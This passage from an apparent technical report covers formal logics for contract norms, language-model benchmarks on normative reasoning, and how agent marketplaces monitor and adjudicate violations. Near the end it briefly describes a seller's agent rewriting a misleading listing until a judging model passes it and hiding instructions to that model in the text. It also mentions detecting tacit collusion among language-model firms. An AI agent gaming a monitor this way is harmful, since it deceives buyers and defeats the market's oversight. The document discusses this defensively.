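A system that has both factual and deontic detachment brings back Chisholm's contradiction. Hansson's ranking does not support factual detachment, so when the crate is still in the warehouse on day six, it does not follow that the seller must send a notice. Unlimited factual detachment yields too many duties. In James Forrester's 1984 example, if Doe kills his mother, he ought to kill her gently. If Doe is in fact going to kill her, it follows that he ought to kill her gently, although he could still refrain. Similarly, a buyer who has merely decided to pay late would already owe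 the surcharge.

Many logicians compromise by allowing factual detachment only when the condition is *settled*, meaning that nobody can change it any more. A missed deadline is settled as soon as the deadline passes, which suits contracts well. A condition such as "the seller can no longer deliver" is harder to handle, because somebody has to judge when it has become true.

José Carmo and Andrew Jones developed this idea in 2002 into a logic with two kinds of derived obligation, ideal and actual. The seller's ideal obligation is to deliver and send no notice, but once it has decided not to deliver, its actual obligation is to send one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "ought" does not seem to have two meanings, and that it is unclear which kind of obligation should guide action, since nobody can satisfy both. The objection has less force in a market, because the operator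 can use the ideal obligation to establish that the seller is in breach and the actual one to determine what the seller should do next.

### Input/output logic

David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre started in 2000 from the observation that norms, unlike descriptions, are neither true nor false. *Reasoning in Non-Probabilistic Uncertainty* (2017) remarks that most deontic logic ignores this distinction. In *input/output logic*, a norm is an ordered pair $(a, x)$, meaning "given $a$, $x$ is obligatory". The facts go in and the duties come out. The sale contract is the set

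$$N = \{(k, d),\; (d, p),\; (d \wedge \neg p,\; s)\}.$$

Let $\mathrm{Cn}(A)$ be everything that follows logically from $A$, and let $N(B)$ be the duties in $N$ whose conditions are in $B$. The basic operation, called simple-minded output, is

$$\mathrm{out}_1(N, A) = \mathrm{Cn}(N(\mathrm{Cn}(A))).$$

The operation draws the consequences of the facts, collects the duties whose conditions they meet, and then draws the consequences of those duties. If the buyer has ordered, the seller has delivered on time and the buyer has not paid on time, the facts are $\{k, d, \neg p\}$. They meet the conditions of all three duties, so the output contains $d$, $p$ and $s$. The pragmatic oddity recurs, because the buyer must pay on time and must also pay the surcharge. In Chisholm's example, the same operation produces duties to deliver and to send a notice. It doesn't produce a contradiction, because it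 never uses a duty as a new input. Stronger operations do reuse duties, and they also produce a duty to send no notice.

*Constrained* input/output logic deals with violations by discarding norms. *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (2026) describes the method as finding the largest sets of norms whose output is consistent with the settled facts, then keeping only the duties that all those sets produce. In Chisholm's example, it discards the norm requiring delivery and keeps the duty to send the notice, which is the right instruction for day six.

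In the sale contract, however, the method drops the norm requiring payment within three days when the buyer misses that deadline, because the norm conflicts with the fact that the buyer has not paid in time. A late buyer then owes only the €100 surcharge and not the price, which no seller would accept. The drafter has to replace $s$ with a duty $q$, "the buyer pays €1,100", or add a separate norm that the price stays due.

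The output also no longer contains the duty that the buyer broke, so a program has to run the unconstrained version too to identify the breach. The constrained logic is *non-monotonic*, which means a new fact can remove a conclusion as well as add one. *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT* (Steen, 2025) translates this kind of reasoning into satisfiability problems, for which fast general-purpose solvers already exist.

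### Chains of reparation

*Defeasible* logics use rules that hold unless a stronger rule or an exception defeats them. Governatori and Rotolo (2006), in *Logic of Violations*, add an operator for what happens after a violation. In their notation $A \otimes B$ means that $A$ is obligatory and that, if someone violates it, $B$ is the reparation. A duty and its contrary-to-duty partner merge into one rule:

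$$
\left.
\begin{aligned}
\text{delivered} &\Rightarrow p\\
\text{delivered},\, \neg p &\Rightarrow q
\end{aligned}
\right\}
\quad\text{become}\quad
\text{delivered} \Rightarrow p \otimes q
$$

After delivery, the buyer must pay €1,000 within three days or, failing that, €1,100. The chain can continue, for example with suspension from the market if the buyer doesn't pay the €1,100 either. Chisholm's example becomes $k \Rightarrow d \otimes c$ and $d \Rightarrow \neg c$, where $d$ is delivery and $c$ is sending a notice. A seller who doesn't deliver must send the notice, since the rule against sending one applies only if the seller actually delivers.

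The order of the terms matters, unlike in an ordinary "or". If the reparation for failing to do $A$ is not doing $A$, the chain requires nothing, and Governatori and Rotolo make $A \otimes \neg A$ equivalent to a sentence that is always true. For example, a rule that buyers must pay within three days or else not pay within three days requires nothing. This is in effect the rule in a market with no late fee or other response to late payment.

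The drawback is that the surcharge can be interpreted in two ways. Governatori and Rotolo treat a contrary-to-duty obligation as a special kind of exception, which gives the person bound by the norm two acceptable options, one less ideal than the other. On this reading, the surcharge looks like the price of extended credit. But a seller that needs the cash on day three to pay its own suppliers would say that the buyer broke the contract and paid compensation. The logic can accommodate the seller's view, since the preferred option still comes first and a program can report which link of the chain the buyer satisfied. It is up to the market to decide whether a buyer that always pays €1,100 deserves a bad reputation.

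### Rules that run against a clock

Programmers who build institutions usually write a norm as a record with four parts: the event that activates it, the duty, the deadline, and the event that ends it. The two payment terms then look like this, for a crate delivered at time $t$:

| Part | Payment | Surcharge |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | The seller delivers | The clock passes $t$ + 3 days with the price unpaid |
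| Duty | The buyer pays €1,000 | The buyer pays €100 |
| Deadline | $t$ + 3 days | None |
| Ends when | The buyer pays or the seller waives the debt | The buyer pays or the seller waives it |

The contract is flawed because it sets no deadline for paying the surcharge. Without one, a buyer that has not yet paid is never in breach. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk, in *A Real-Time Semantics for Norms with Deadlines*, discuss the argument that duties to achieve something must have deadlines if software is to apply them.

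The *event calculus* provides a logic for such records. It describes a changing world through *fluents*, which are statements that can start and stop being true, such as "the buyer owes €1,000". Hashmi, Governatori and Wynn, in *Modeling Obligations with Event-Calculus*, use it for business rules. Its main axiom is, in essence,

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{HoldsAt}(f, t_2) \leftarrow\;& \text{Happens}(e, t_1) \wedge \text{Initiates}(e, f, t_1)\\
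&\wedge\; t_1 < t_2 \wedge \neg\text{Clipped}(t_1, f, t_2).
\end{aligned}
$$

A fluent $f$ holds at $t_2$ if an earlier event $e$ started it and no event in between stopped ("clipped") it. Delivery starts the debt and payment stops it. A deadline event on day three starts the surcharge if the debt still holds.

Hashmi and colleagues found that the standard event calculus fits legal duties poorly. A fluent begins at the instant after its triggering event, whereas some duties start at once and others after a delay. An event also has no effect if it "initiates" a fluent that is already true. Suppose the seller delivers two crates to the same buyer a day apart and the fluent is "the buyer owes €1,000". The second delivery changes nothing, and one payment clears both debts, so the drafter has to number the debts to keep them separate. Hashmi and colleagues add predicates that give each obligation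 its own trigger and delay. The event calculus can also be slow, and the OCeAN team's auctions written in it slowed down as the number of agents grew.

### Commitments and the grammar of institutions

Neither the record nor the event calculus requires a drafter to name the person who is owed the duty. In the 1990s Munindar Singh, a computer scientist at North Carolina State University, made that person part of the notation. A *social commitment* $C(x, y, a, b)$ means that debtor $x$ is committed to creditor $y$ to bring about $b$ if $a$ becomes true. The contract contains

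$$C(\text{seller}, \text{buyer}, k, d), \qquad C(\text{buyer}, \text{seller}, d, p).$$

A commitment has a life cycle. The payment commitment is conditional when the parties agree to it. Delivery makes it unconditional, and the buyer then either discharges it by paying or violates it by missing the deadline. The seller can release the buyer or assign the debt to someone else, as firms do when they sell their invoices. The buyer can delegate the payment to a bank, or cancel and face any penalty the rules impose.

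Singh's commitments depend on what agents have publicly said and done, so an outsider can check them without knowing an agent's beliefs. This makes them well suited to open systems. However, the surcharge needs a separate commitment with the condition "delivered and not paid within three days", and the basic notation does not mark that commitment as the consequence of a breach.

Political scientists reached a similar format from the study of human institutions. Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom, in *A Grammar of Institutions* (1995), break institutional statements into five parts, whose initials give the name ADICO:

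- **Attributes**, the people to whom the statement applies: the buyer
- **Deontic**, the "must", "may" or "must not": must
- **Aim**, the action: pay €1,000
- **Conditions**, when and where: within three days of delivery
- **Or else**, the sanction: owe a further 10%

A statement with all five parts is a *rule*. One that lacks only the "or else" is a *norm*, and one that also lacks the deontic is a *shared strategy*, such as "buyers pay within three days". The payment term is therefore a rule, while the delivery term is only a norm because the contract attaches no consequence to late delivery. Crawford and Ostrom also require an "or else" to be supported by other norms or rules, so that somebody monitors conduct and somebody is responsible for imposing the sanction. Grossi and colleagues' check norms and reaction norms serve the same purposes in software.

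ADICO is useful for spotting what a draft has left out, but it isn't a logic. A program that has sorted the contract into five parts still needs some other method to work out what the buyer owes today.

In actual contracts, late payment can have consequences beyond a fee. *A Web-Based Environment for the Specification and Generation of Smart Legal Contracts* (2025) uses a contract for selling home-generated electricity, to be written in Symboleo, a formal contract language. A late buyer owes a late fee set as a percentage of the debt, much as in the test case, but the seller may also suspend all of its own duties until the buyer has paid in full. The seller's right to suspend is a permission to switch off other norms, which none of the versions of the sale contract above can express without an addition.

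### Does a broken duty persist?

Programs also need to know what kind of duty they are checking. An *achievement* obligation requires somebody to do something at least once in a given period, such as delivering a crate. A *maintenance* obligation requires something to be true throughout, such as keeping the fish below 4°C on the way. Hashmi and colleagues' definitions differ in one quantifier. For an obligation $o$ in force from time $n$ to time $m$, with $\text{State}(k)$ the set of things true at time $k$, the conditions for a violation are

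$$
\begin{aligned}
&\text{Achievement:} && o \notin \text{State}(k) \text{ for every } k \text{ from } n \text{ to } m\\
&\text{Maintenance:} && o \notin \text{State}(k) \text{ for some } k \text{ from } n \text{ to } m
\end{aligned}
$$

A program can therefore report a warm lorry immediately but has to wait for the deadline before it reports a missing crate. The achievement condition covers only duties that an agent must perform while they are in force. Other duties are *pre-emptive*, meaning an agent can perform them early. If the payment duty starts at delivery and isn't pre-emptive, a buyer who paid with the order is in breach three days after the crate arrives. Any human trader would accept the early payment, but for software to accept it, the drafter has to mark the duty as pre-emptive.

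Intuition and law both suggest that breaking a duty doesn't cancel it. Governatori and Rotolo find it "quite odd" to say that it does. *Obligation-Producing Actions* (2026) presents a logic, intended partly for machine-readable contracts, in which obligations continue until something explicitly stops them. Hashmi and colleagues let the drafter choose whether an obligation survives a violation. A *perdurant* obligation stays in force after its deadline, so a debtor who misses the deadline owes both the original duty and any penalty.

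The duty to pay is clearly perdurant, and treating it that way keeps the price from vanishing as it does in constrained input/output logic. Keeping the price and the surcharge as separate duties also differs in practice from imposing a single duty to pay €1,100. If the buyer sends €1,000 on day four, a program with separate duties records the price as paid and €100 as outstanding, while a program with the single duty records that the buyer has not yet complied at all.

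An obligation to deliver goods by day five may or may not continue after the deadline. A buyer of printer paper still wants it on day six, but a caterer with a wedding on day five has no use for the fish a day late. If the sale contract doesn't say whether the obligation continues, a human judge would look at the purpose of the purchase, but software needs an explicit term.

### Can language models read and write such rules?

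In an agent economy, language models would have to apply rules like these, and people might also ask them to formalise the rules. Researchers have tested both skills, but on models weaker than today's, so the scores are better evidence of where errors arise than of how many to expect now.

*Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando et al., 2025) tested five models on 640 one-step inferences about obligation and permission. OpenAI's GPT-4o got 84% right without examples and 97% when the prompt included one example of each pattern. Most models did badly on the step from "must" to "may", yet tended to accept the logically equivalent step from "may not" to "need not". Some of these mistakes came from the wording. For example, given a duty to look after one's health, GPT-4o declined to conclude that one "can choose to" do so, and a careful human might decline too. The models also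 tended to accept Ross's inference from a duty to do one thing to a duty to do that thing or another. Standard deontic logic allows it, but the researchers marked it wrong. GPT-4o also scored 94% on sentences that fit common sense but 72% on ones that contradict it, although the logical forms were the same. This weakness is less excusable, because contracts can contain unusual terms that an agent must still follow.

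Applying a long rulebook to a case is closer to what agents in a market would do. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 tasks on US taxes, airline baggage fees, immigration appeals and state housing law. Models could answer directly or translate the rules and facts into Prolog, a logic programming language, and let a solver compute the answer. OpenAI's o3 achieved the best result on 35 hard tax calculations, scoring 44.4% by writing Prolog, with a margin of error of about 16 points either way. On 80 hard baggage problems, o3 scored 91% with worked examples in the prompt and 19% without them.

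The errors varied with the type of rule. In housing law, more than nine in ten came from choosing the wrong rule. In tax calculations, the most common error was finding the right rule but encoding the wrong facts, and in baggage fees it was arithmetic or a misapplied threshold. A 10% surcharge is most like the baggage fees. In general, a large share of the failures were confident wrong answers rather than programs that failed to run, so crashes would not be a reliable way to detect mistakes in a market.

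Better access to the rules can help. *DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026) put the statute in a file that models could search while running their own calculations. GPT-5.2, with its extended reasoning switched off, rose from 30% to 60% on the hard tax problems, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 36% to 54%. But a smaller open model, Qwen3.5-35B, fell from 34% to 11%. Publishing a rulebook in this form could therefore help some traders' agents and make others perform worse.

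In *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025) had models translate the complaint-handling provisions of an Australian telecommunications code into defeasible deontic logic and compared the results with an expert's 52 rules. The best overall performer, a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on similar examples, produced 45 rules, of which 36 matched the expert's in both condition and duty. In the experiments they compared with the expert's version, the models labelled every obligation, permission and prohibition correctly but had more trouble stating conditions correctly and including every rule. One output listed the circumstances in which a supplier may close a complaint but left out the rule that it must otherwise keep the complaint open.

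The expert's version is an unreliable standard, however. Horner and colleagues cite an experiment in which three experienced coders formalised the same parts of the Australian Copyright Act. When they worked independently, none of their rules were identical and about 3% matched in meaning. After they agreed on a vocabulary, matches in meaning rose to between 26% and 53%. A model's version that differs from the expert's may therefore reflect a different reading of the law rather than a mistake. For a market, this is a strong reason to publish one formal version of each rule, with a fixed vocabulary, instead of letting every agent translate the prose for itself.

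None of these tests singles out duties that arise from a violation, so they give little indication of how a model would handle the seller's position on day six.

### What survives translation

The formalisms preserve different parts of the sale contract.

| Formalism | Deadlines | Surcharge | Who owes whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deontic logic | Hidden in the letters | Yes, with the pragmatic oddity | No |
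| Conditional obligation | Hidden in the letters | Yes, once lateness is settled | No |
| Input/output logic | Hidden in the letters | Yes, but the constrained version can drop the price | No |
| Reparation chains | Hidden in the letters | Yes, as the second-best option | No |
| Event calculus | Yes | Yes, through a deadline event | If the drafter adds it |
| Commitments | If the drafter adds a clock | As a separate commitment | Yes |
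| ADICO | In words only | Yes, as the "or else" | Only who owes |

No single row has everything, but a designer can capture all three terms by combining commitments to identify the parties, the event calculus to track time, and reparation chains to link each breach to its consequence. The designer still needs evidence of whether the crate arrived and a way to decide which norm wins when two conflict.

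Other common terms are hard to capture in any of these notations. Suppose the contract required the seller to make "reasonable efforts" to deliver within five days. A logician can write $Or$, with $r$ for "the seller makes reasonable efforts", and every formalism will process it correctly. But $r$ doesn't capture the judgement that the term calls for, and somebody has to tell the program whether $r$ is true. The drafter could instead add a constitutive norm under which booking a courier within 24 hours counts as reasonable effort. This is easy to check, but it changes the duty. A seller's agent could comply in full by booking a courier it knew to be unreliable, while an agent that delivered the crate itself would be in breach.

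Good faith is even harder to express in logic, because people can act in bad faith without breaking any specific rule. The buyer has three days from delivery to pay. If delivery is counted from when the buyer's agent confirms receipt, the agent can wait two weeks to confirm and still pay on time. A drafter who notices this can add a deadline for confirming, but a list of specific norms cannot replace a general duty of good faith, which also covers tricks that nobody noticed.

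Intention is missing for a different reason. Commitments and event records deliberately leave out what agents think, because nobody in an open market can inspect it. A buyer that forgot to pay and one that held back the money to earn interest leave the same entry in the log, and both owe €1,100. That entry is enough to justify a surcharge but not to establish fraud, for which a court has to decide whether the seller ever meant to deliver. It is far from clear what would count as evidence of that intention when the seller was a language model acting on a one-line instruction from its owner.

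## How an institution establishes that a rule was broken

Suppose the buyer in the sale contract pays the €1,000 two days after the crate arrives. The money moves between bank accounts, outside the market's software. Before the market can treat the debt as settled, someone has to report the transfer, a constitutive norm has to turn the report into an institutional fact, and a monitor has to compare that fact with the norms in force. A *monitor* is the component that observes events and reports which norms agents have followed or broken. An error at any of these steps can wrongly put an honest buyer in default or leave a real default undetected.

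### What counts as what

The philosopher John Searle gave constitutive norms the form "X counts as Y in context C". *Governing Governance* (King, 2016) gives the example of a piece of paper with certain European Union symbols, which counts as money in the context of the Union. In an electronic market, X is usually a message, and its effect depends on the context. For example, "2,600 pesetas" is a bid in the auction room but can be a payment in the settlement scene.

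Constitutive norms can build on one another. *Electronic Institutions with Normative Environments for Agent-based E-contracting* (Lopes Cardoso, 2010) sets out the rules behind ANTE, the framework for contracts that agents carry out beyond an institution's control. One rule counts a messenger's report as the delivery of a message. Another counts the delivery of a message that names a product and a quantity as an order, which obliges the seller to deliver the goods.

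Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot used the same idea to explain who can create such facts. An agent has *institutional power* if its act, performed in a certain role, counts as creating an institutional fact. Anyone can read out the words of a civil wedding, but the couple are married only if the reader is a registrar or holds an equivalent office. Power differs from permission, as OCeAN's treatment of forbidden bids showed. It also does not depend on accuracy, so a bank with the power to certify payments creates the fact "the buyer has paid" even if a clerk typed the wrong invoice number.

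### Reports from banks and carriers

ANTE gives this power to three roles: a bank certifies payments, a delivery tracker certifies deliveries, and a messenger certifies that documents have arrived. In simplified notation, with $r$ for the invoice number, $x$ for the payer, $y$ for the payee and $m$ for the amount, the rule for payments is

$$\text{said}(b, \text{transfer}(r,x,y,m)) \wedge \text{role}(b, \text{bank}) \rightarrow \text{fact}(\text{payment}(r,x,y,m)).$$

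A buyer's own claim to have paid matches no rule, so it has no effect. The invoice number distinguishes between two debts of €1,000, whereas the drafter had to do this in the standard event calculus.

The parties can also establish a payment without a bank, if their statements match:

$$\text{said}(x, \text{paid}(r,y,m)) \wedge \text{said}(y, \text{collected}(r,x,m)) \rightarrow \text{fact}(\text{payment}(r,x,y,m)).$$

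Lopes Cardoso leaves open whether the payee's statement would be enough by itself. For an ordinary debt it probably would, since admitting payment is against the seller's own interest. But if completed sales improve a seller's reputation, even matching statements from buyer and seller are risky, because the two can collude to certify sales that never happened.

Fornara and colleagues describe the resulting record as an image of the relevant real-world transactions, and that image is built entirely from the agents' statements. In Searle's sense, the brute fact would be the crate on the doorstep, but Lopes Cardoso applies the term to the statements, because they are all the software receives. The record can therefore be perfect about who said what and still be wrong about whether the crate arrived.

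Under these rules the monitor looks for proof of fulfilment, and records a violation if no proof has arrived by the deadline. Lopes Cardoso assumes that agents will supply the proof because they benefit from showing they complied. This assumption is reasonable for duties to pay or deliver. Prohibitions are much harder to monitor, because the institution would have to observe everything an agent does. For example, a seller that passes on a buyer's data in breach of contract will not report it, and the buyer may never find out.

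### Deadlines and late reports

Comparing a fact with a deadline sounds trivial, but Lopes Cardoso needed several attempts. The first pair of rules gave no verdict if the payment and the deadline fell at the same instant. A revised pair could miss a violation if the software ran the rules only after a late payment had come in. Time stamps solve both problems. For an obligation to bring about $f$ before time $d$, the final rules are in essence

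$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{fact}(f) \text{ at } t \;\wedge\; t < d &\;\rightarrow\; \text{fulfilled}\\
\text{time } d \text{ has come} \;\wedge\; \neg(\text{fact}(f) \text{ at } t \;\wedge\; t < d) &\;\rightarrow\; \text{violated}
\end{aligned}
$$

The revised rules accept a payment made exactly at the deadline, but the time-stamped rules treat it as late, so a drafter still has to decide whether the contract should count such a payment as on time.

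A late report can lead the institution to record a violation that didn't occur. Suppose the buyer pays on the last permitted day, but the bank reports the payment the next morning. When the deadline passes, the institution has no record of the payment, so it records a violation. The rules prevent this only under the assumption that the institution registers every fact the moment it happens. Lopes Cardoso concedes that without this assumption, the institution might have to retract some violations.

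A later version of the model borrows from the United Nations convention on international sales of goods. The convention lets each side give the other extra time, and lets a seller remedy a failure after the delivery date, at its own expense, if it can do so without unreasonable delay. Lopes Cardoso therefore separates a missed deadline from a broken obligation. If the third day passes without payment, the monitor records only a missed deadline. The buyer can still fulfil the obligation by paying, until the seller *denounces* the failure in a message to the institution. After that, the obligation is permanently violated. The model also covers goods that arrive too early, which the convention allows a buyer to refuse.

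This arrangement makes late reports less harmful, because an honest seller can check its own bank account and has no reason to denounce a buyer whose money has already arrived. It also lets the party who suffers a delay decide how much it matters. However, a small supplier may be afraid to denounce its largest customer. The customer's record would then show many missed deadlines but no violations, and the customer would look reliable in a market that publishes only violations.

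### False and disputed reports

*Monitoring Compliance with E-Contracts and Norms* (Modgil, Oren and colleagues) describes two ways to cheat when a company's finance department owes money to a supplier. If only the supplier's report counts as evidence of payment, the supplier can keep quiet about a payment and have the payer punished. If a message announcing the payment counts as evidence, the payer can send the message and keep the money. The paper's remedy is for the parties to agree beforehand what will count as fulfilment or violation, and whom they trust to observe it. They could agree that money in the supplier's account counts as payment and that a third party will check the account. A record of this agreement also makes it harder for either side to contest a sanction later.

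The remedy depends on the third party being honest and careful. ANTE's rules give banks and carriers their power but don't regulate how they use it. Lopes Cardoso suggests that taking on such a role could amount to a contract with the institution, so a carrier that certified a delivery it never made would be in breach of that contract. Someone would have to prove that breach too, the same regress that Grossi and colleagues found with inspectors.

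Signed logs solve part of the problem. Each agent signs its messages with a cryptographic key, and each log entry contains a short code computed from the entry before it, so an altered entry no longer matches the code in the next one. If other parties hold copies of the latest code, even the market's operator can't rewrite the record undetected. A carrier can't deny having reported a delivery, and a trader can show a court what the operator knew when it imposed a fine. But a signature proves only who made a statement, so a carrier can still sign a false report that a crate has arrived.

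To establish where the crate is, the institution needs a second source. Suppose a carrier wrongly reports an arrival in 2% of the cases where no crate has come, and a sensor at the buyer's door makes the same mistake equally often. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in only 0.04% of those cases. But if the sensor gets its data from the carrier's scanner, its report adds no evidence.

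Witnesses can also pool different information. *A Model for Collaborative Runtime Verification*, by Testerink, Bulling and Dastani, proposes a network of local monitors, each of which observes only part of the system and can receive input from the others. The sale contract needs something like this because the carrier knows when the crate arrived and the bank knows when the buyer paid, but neither can tell alone whether the buyer paid within three days of delivery.

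Monitoring has to be funded. *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and Kash, 2016) describes a scheme in which agents earn tokens, called *scrip*, by monitoring one another. The fees agents pay in scrip to use the system's services fund the scheme, so it does not depend on fines, which may be impossible to collect from an agent that can leave and return under another identity. In some cases, no agent violates a norm in equilibrium, where no agent could do better by changing only its own behaviour. In other cases, the designer can make violations as rare as desired but cannot eliminate them. In simulations with as few as 1,000 agents, the tokens quickly settled into the distribution the scheme needs.

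A correct finding may still need an explanation. Modgil and colleagues want monitors to give reasons for each violation they report, so that people can assign responsibility and recognise mitigating circumstances. They tested a prototype on an aerospace contract. In that industry, service sites at airports must repair engines within a set time and are sometimes forbidden to use parts from certain makers. A site could miss its deadline because every permitted maker had run out of a part. If the monitor reported only "violated", the finding would be correct, but people could blame the site for a shortage it did not cause.

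### What a monitor can distinguish

Even with honest witnesses, some norms depend on facts that nobody in the system can observe. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2014), in *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors*, give an exact account of this limit. They define a monitor by a finite set $\Phi$ of yes-or-no questions that it can ask about the state of the system. Two states that give the same answers to every question are indistinguishable, so a monitor with $k$ questions can tell apart at most $2^k$ kinds of state. Two histories are indistinguishable if they match in this way at every step. For a history $\rho$ and a norm $n$, the monitor's verdict on whether $\rho$ violates $n$ is

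$$
m_\Phi(\rho, n) =
\begin{cases}
\text{true} & \text{if every history that looks like } \rho \text{ violates } n\\
\text{false} & \text{if no history that looks like } \rho \text{ violates } n\\
\text{undefined} & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

A monitor is *perfect* for a norm if it never returns "undefined" for that norm, so it can be perfect for one norm and imperfect for another.

In one example, a road has a limit of 60 mph, and cars travel at 60, 70 or 80. A camera can detect only whether a car is going faster than 70. A car at 80 triggers the camera, so the verdict on whether it was speeding is "true". The camera cannot distinguish a car at 60, which is within the limit, from one at 70, which is not, so the verdict on both is "undefined". The camera can therefore never establish that a car obeyed the limit. If the limit were 70, the same camera would give the correct verdict on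 every car.

One response is to add information. In 2013, Nils Bulling, Mehdi Dastani and Max Knobbout studied how to combine limited monitors into one that is adequate for a given norm. They wrote norms as formulas of linear temporal logic, which describes how things change over time, and evaluated them over infinite histories. This lets them express more kinds of norm than Alechina and colleagues, who restrict themselves to obligations and prohibitions with a condition and a deadline, evaluated over finite histories, and argue that this suits systems that need checking while they run.

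### Replacing a norm with one that can be checked

When extra information takes too many resources to collect or does not exist, the designer can change the norm. Alechina and colleagues show how to compute a weaker norm that the monitor can check perfectly. Anyone who violates the weaker norm also violates the original, so the monitor never flags an innocent agent, though it misses some violations of the original norm.

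The method uses two kinds of substitute for a description $A$ that the monitor cannot check. The *inner approximation* $A^-$ covers only the observable cases in which $A$ is certainly true. The *outer approximation* $A^+$ covers every observable case in which $A$ might be true. For a norm with condition $c$, deadline $d$ and an obligation $O$ or prohibition $P$ concerning $\varphi$, the best replacements are

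$$
\begin{aligned}
(c,\, O(\varphi),\, d) &\;\text{ becomes }\; (c^-,\, O(\varphi^+),\, d^-)\\
(c,\, P(\varphi),\, d) &\;\text{ becomes }\; (c^-,\, P(\varphi^-),\, d^+)
\end{aligned}
$$

On the road, the prohibition on driving faster than 60 becomes a prohibition on driving faster than 70. The seller's duty to deliver might change like this, in a market that records only dates and relies on a carrier's scans:

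| Part of the norm | What the contract requires | What the market can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | The buyer has ordered | The buyer has ordered through the market |
| Duty | Sound goods reach the buyer | A parcel reaches the buyer's address |
| Deadline | Noon on day five | The end of day five |

Every change favours the seller, who could comply with the enforceable version by sending a box of ice. Alechina and colleagues prove that any other norm of this form that the monitor can check, and that never flags an innocent agent, misses at least as many violations. The time needed to find the best replacement can grow exponentially with the size of the norms, but a designer has to find one only when the rules or the monitors change.

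Alechina and colleagues choose to err in this direction because agents should not be "punished unfairly". This harms buyers with a box of ice. They also argue that agents need to know which norms are in force to decide rationally whether to comply. Telling them is fair, but every driver then learns that 70 is safe. A market can reduce the harm by using the weaker version of the norm for automatic sanctions and the original for complaints that a person investigates.

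### False alarms

In this theory, a monitor may be unable to check everything it needs to, but the checks it can make are always correct. A fraud detector or a language model that reads listings will sometimes be wrong, and when most trades are honest, even a small error rate produces many false accusations.

Take 1,000 trades, of which 20 violate a norm. A monitor that catches 90% of violations finds 18 of them. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the 980 honest trades, it raises another 49 alarms. That makes 67 alarms, of which 18 are correct. In general, if a share $v$ of trades are violations and the monitor flags a share $s$ of the violations and a share $f$ of the honest trades, the share of alarms that are correct is

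$$\frac{sv}{sv + f(1-v)} = \frac{0.9 \times 0.02}{0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.05 \times 0.98} \approx 0.27.$$

A market that fined every trader the monitor flagged would be wrong almost three times out of four, whatever the size of the fine. The result depends heavily on how common violations are:

| Violations per 1,000 trades | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
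| 2 | 1.8 | 49.9 | 3% |
| 20 | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| 200 | 180 | 40 | 82% |

As dishonest trades become rarer, a larger share of the same monitor's alarms will be false. An operator who tests it on a sample with equal numbers of honest and dishonest trades would find about 95% of its alarms correct, and could badly overestimate how many would be correct in use.

Reducing false alarms raises the share of correct alarms far more than catching the last few violations does. In the original example, the monitor could flag only about one honest trade in 1,000 if 95% of its alarms were to be correct. A second check with the same error rates, applied only to flagged trades, would leave about 19 alarms, of which 87% would be correct, but the market would miss about four violations instead of two. These figures assume that the two checks err independently, so a second language model that reads the same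 misleading invoice may add little.

People can review the alarms instead, but only in small markets. At a million trades a day, the same rates produce 67,000 alarms. Even at ten minutes each, reviewing them would take about 1,400 people working eight-hour days.

These figures also affect how an institution should write its constitutive norms. At a rate of 27%, an alarm should count as grounds for asking the seller for the carrier's receipt, not as a violation, because an honest seller can provide the receipt with little effort.

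### Conduct that shows only as a pattern

Some violations can't be detected by looking at any single trade. In *tacit collusion*, sellers keep prices high without agreeing to, because each has learned that undercutting the others starts a price war. Suppose four sellers of the same goods all charge €12 for a month. They may be colluding, or their supplier may have raised its prices. Each sale is lawful, and the price record is the same in both cases.

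If the monitor sees only prices, and every pattern of prices has some innocent explanation, then no observation can prove collusion. Under Alechina and colleagues' method, the best enforceable replacement for "sellers must not collude" is then a prohibition that nobody can violate.

A market therefore has to accept some risk of false accusations, collect more information, or change what sellers can do. Statistical detectors, including one that researchers have tried on language-model firms in a simulated market, accept the risk. The false-alarm calculation applies to these detectors too, and their error rates are hard to measure in a real market because nobody has a reliable list of past collusion.

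The operator could learn more by examining the sellers' costs, or by introducing a low-priced rival for a few days to see whether the others respond with sudden, coordinated price cuts. An innocent seller may also cut its price to meet a new rival, so this test would narrow the possible explanations without settling the matter. The operator could also regiment the flow of information, for example by making sellers submit sealed prices and publishing them only after a delay. Sellers would find it harder to spot and punish undercutting, and nobody would have to prove that a rule was broken, but buyers could no longer compare current prices.

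### Terms that need judgement

Other violations can be detected from a single message, but only by someone who understands it. For example, a seller might list hake as "fresh for today's market" when the boat landed it the previous evening. Whether this is misleading depends on what buyers at that market expect.

As with "reasonable efforts", designers can replace such terms with signs that software can check. Alechina and colleagues mention a university rule that lecturers must return feedback by a deadline. Software cannot easily tell whether the feedback is good, but it can check that the message contains a grade and a minimum amount of text for each part of the work. A fish market could similarly require every listing to state the landing time, then check that time against the port's records. This would catch false times but not a misleading listing in which every statement is true, such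 as one that gives the correct landing time but omits that the refrigeration failed overnight.

For the rest, the institution needs a judge and a constitutive norm that makes the judge's ruling count as a finding that the listing is misleading. The ruling counts whether the judge is a person or a model, and even if the ruling is wrong.

Human judges are slow, and they may disagree, as the coders who formalised the Australian Copyright Act did. A language model can read every listing and apply one standard to all of them. But if a seller's agent has access to the same model, the agent can rewrite a misleading listing until the model passes it, and can hide instructions to the judging model in the text. The DeonticBench results also suggest that the model's apparent confidence may not help to identify its mistakes. An institution can divide the work by having several different models read each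 listing and sending a person the cases on which they disagree, along with a random sample of the cases on which they agree. The sample matters because models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes.

### Appeals

Some wrong findings will survive every check, so traders need a way to challenge them. An appeal is useful only if the trader can see the evidence and the reasons, which is another reason to sign logs and to provide the explanations that Modgil and colleagues require. Whoever hears the appeal should also not rely on the same source as the original finding. If that source was a faulty scanner, a panel that reads the scanner's log will repeat the mistake. Appeals also have to be cheap. An honest trader who faces a €10 fine and a €20 fee to contest it will pay the fine, and the operator may take the lack of appeals as a sign that its monitor works well.

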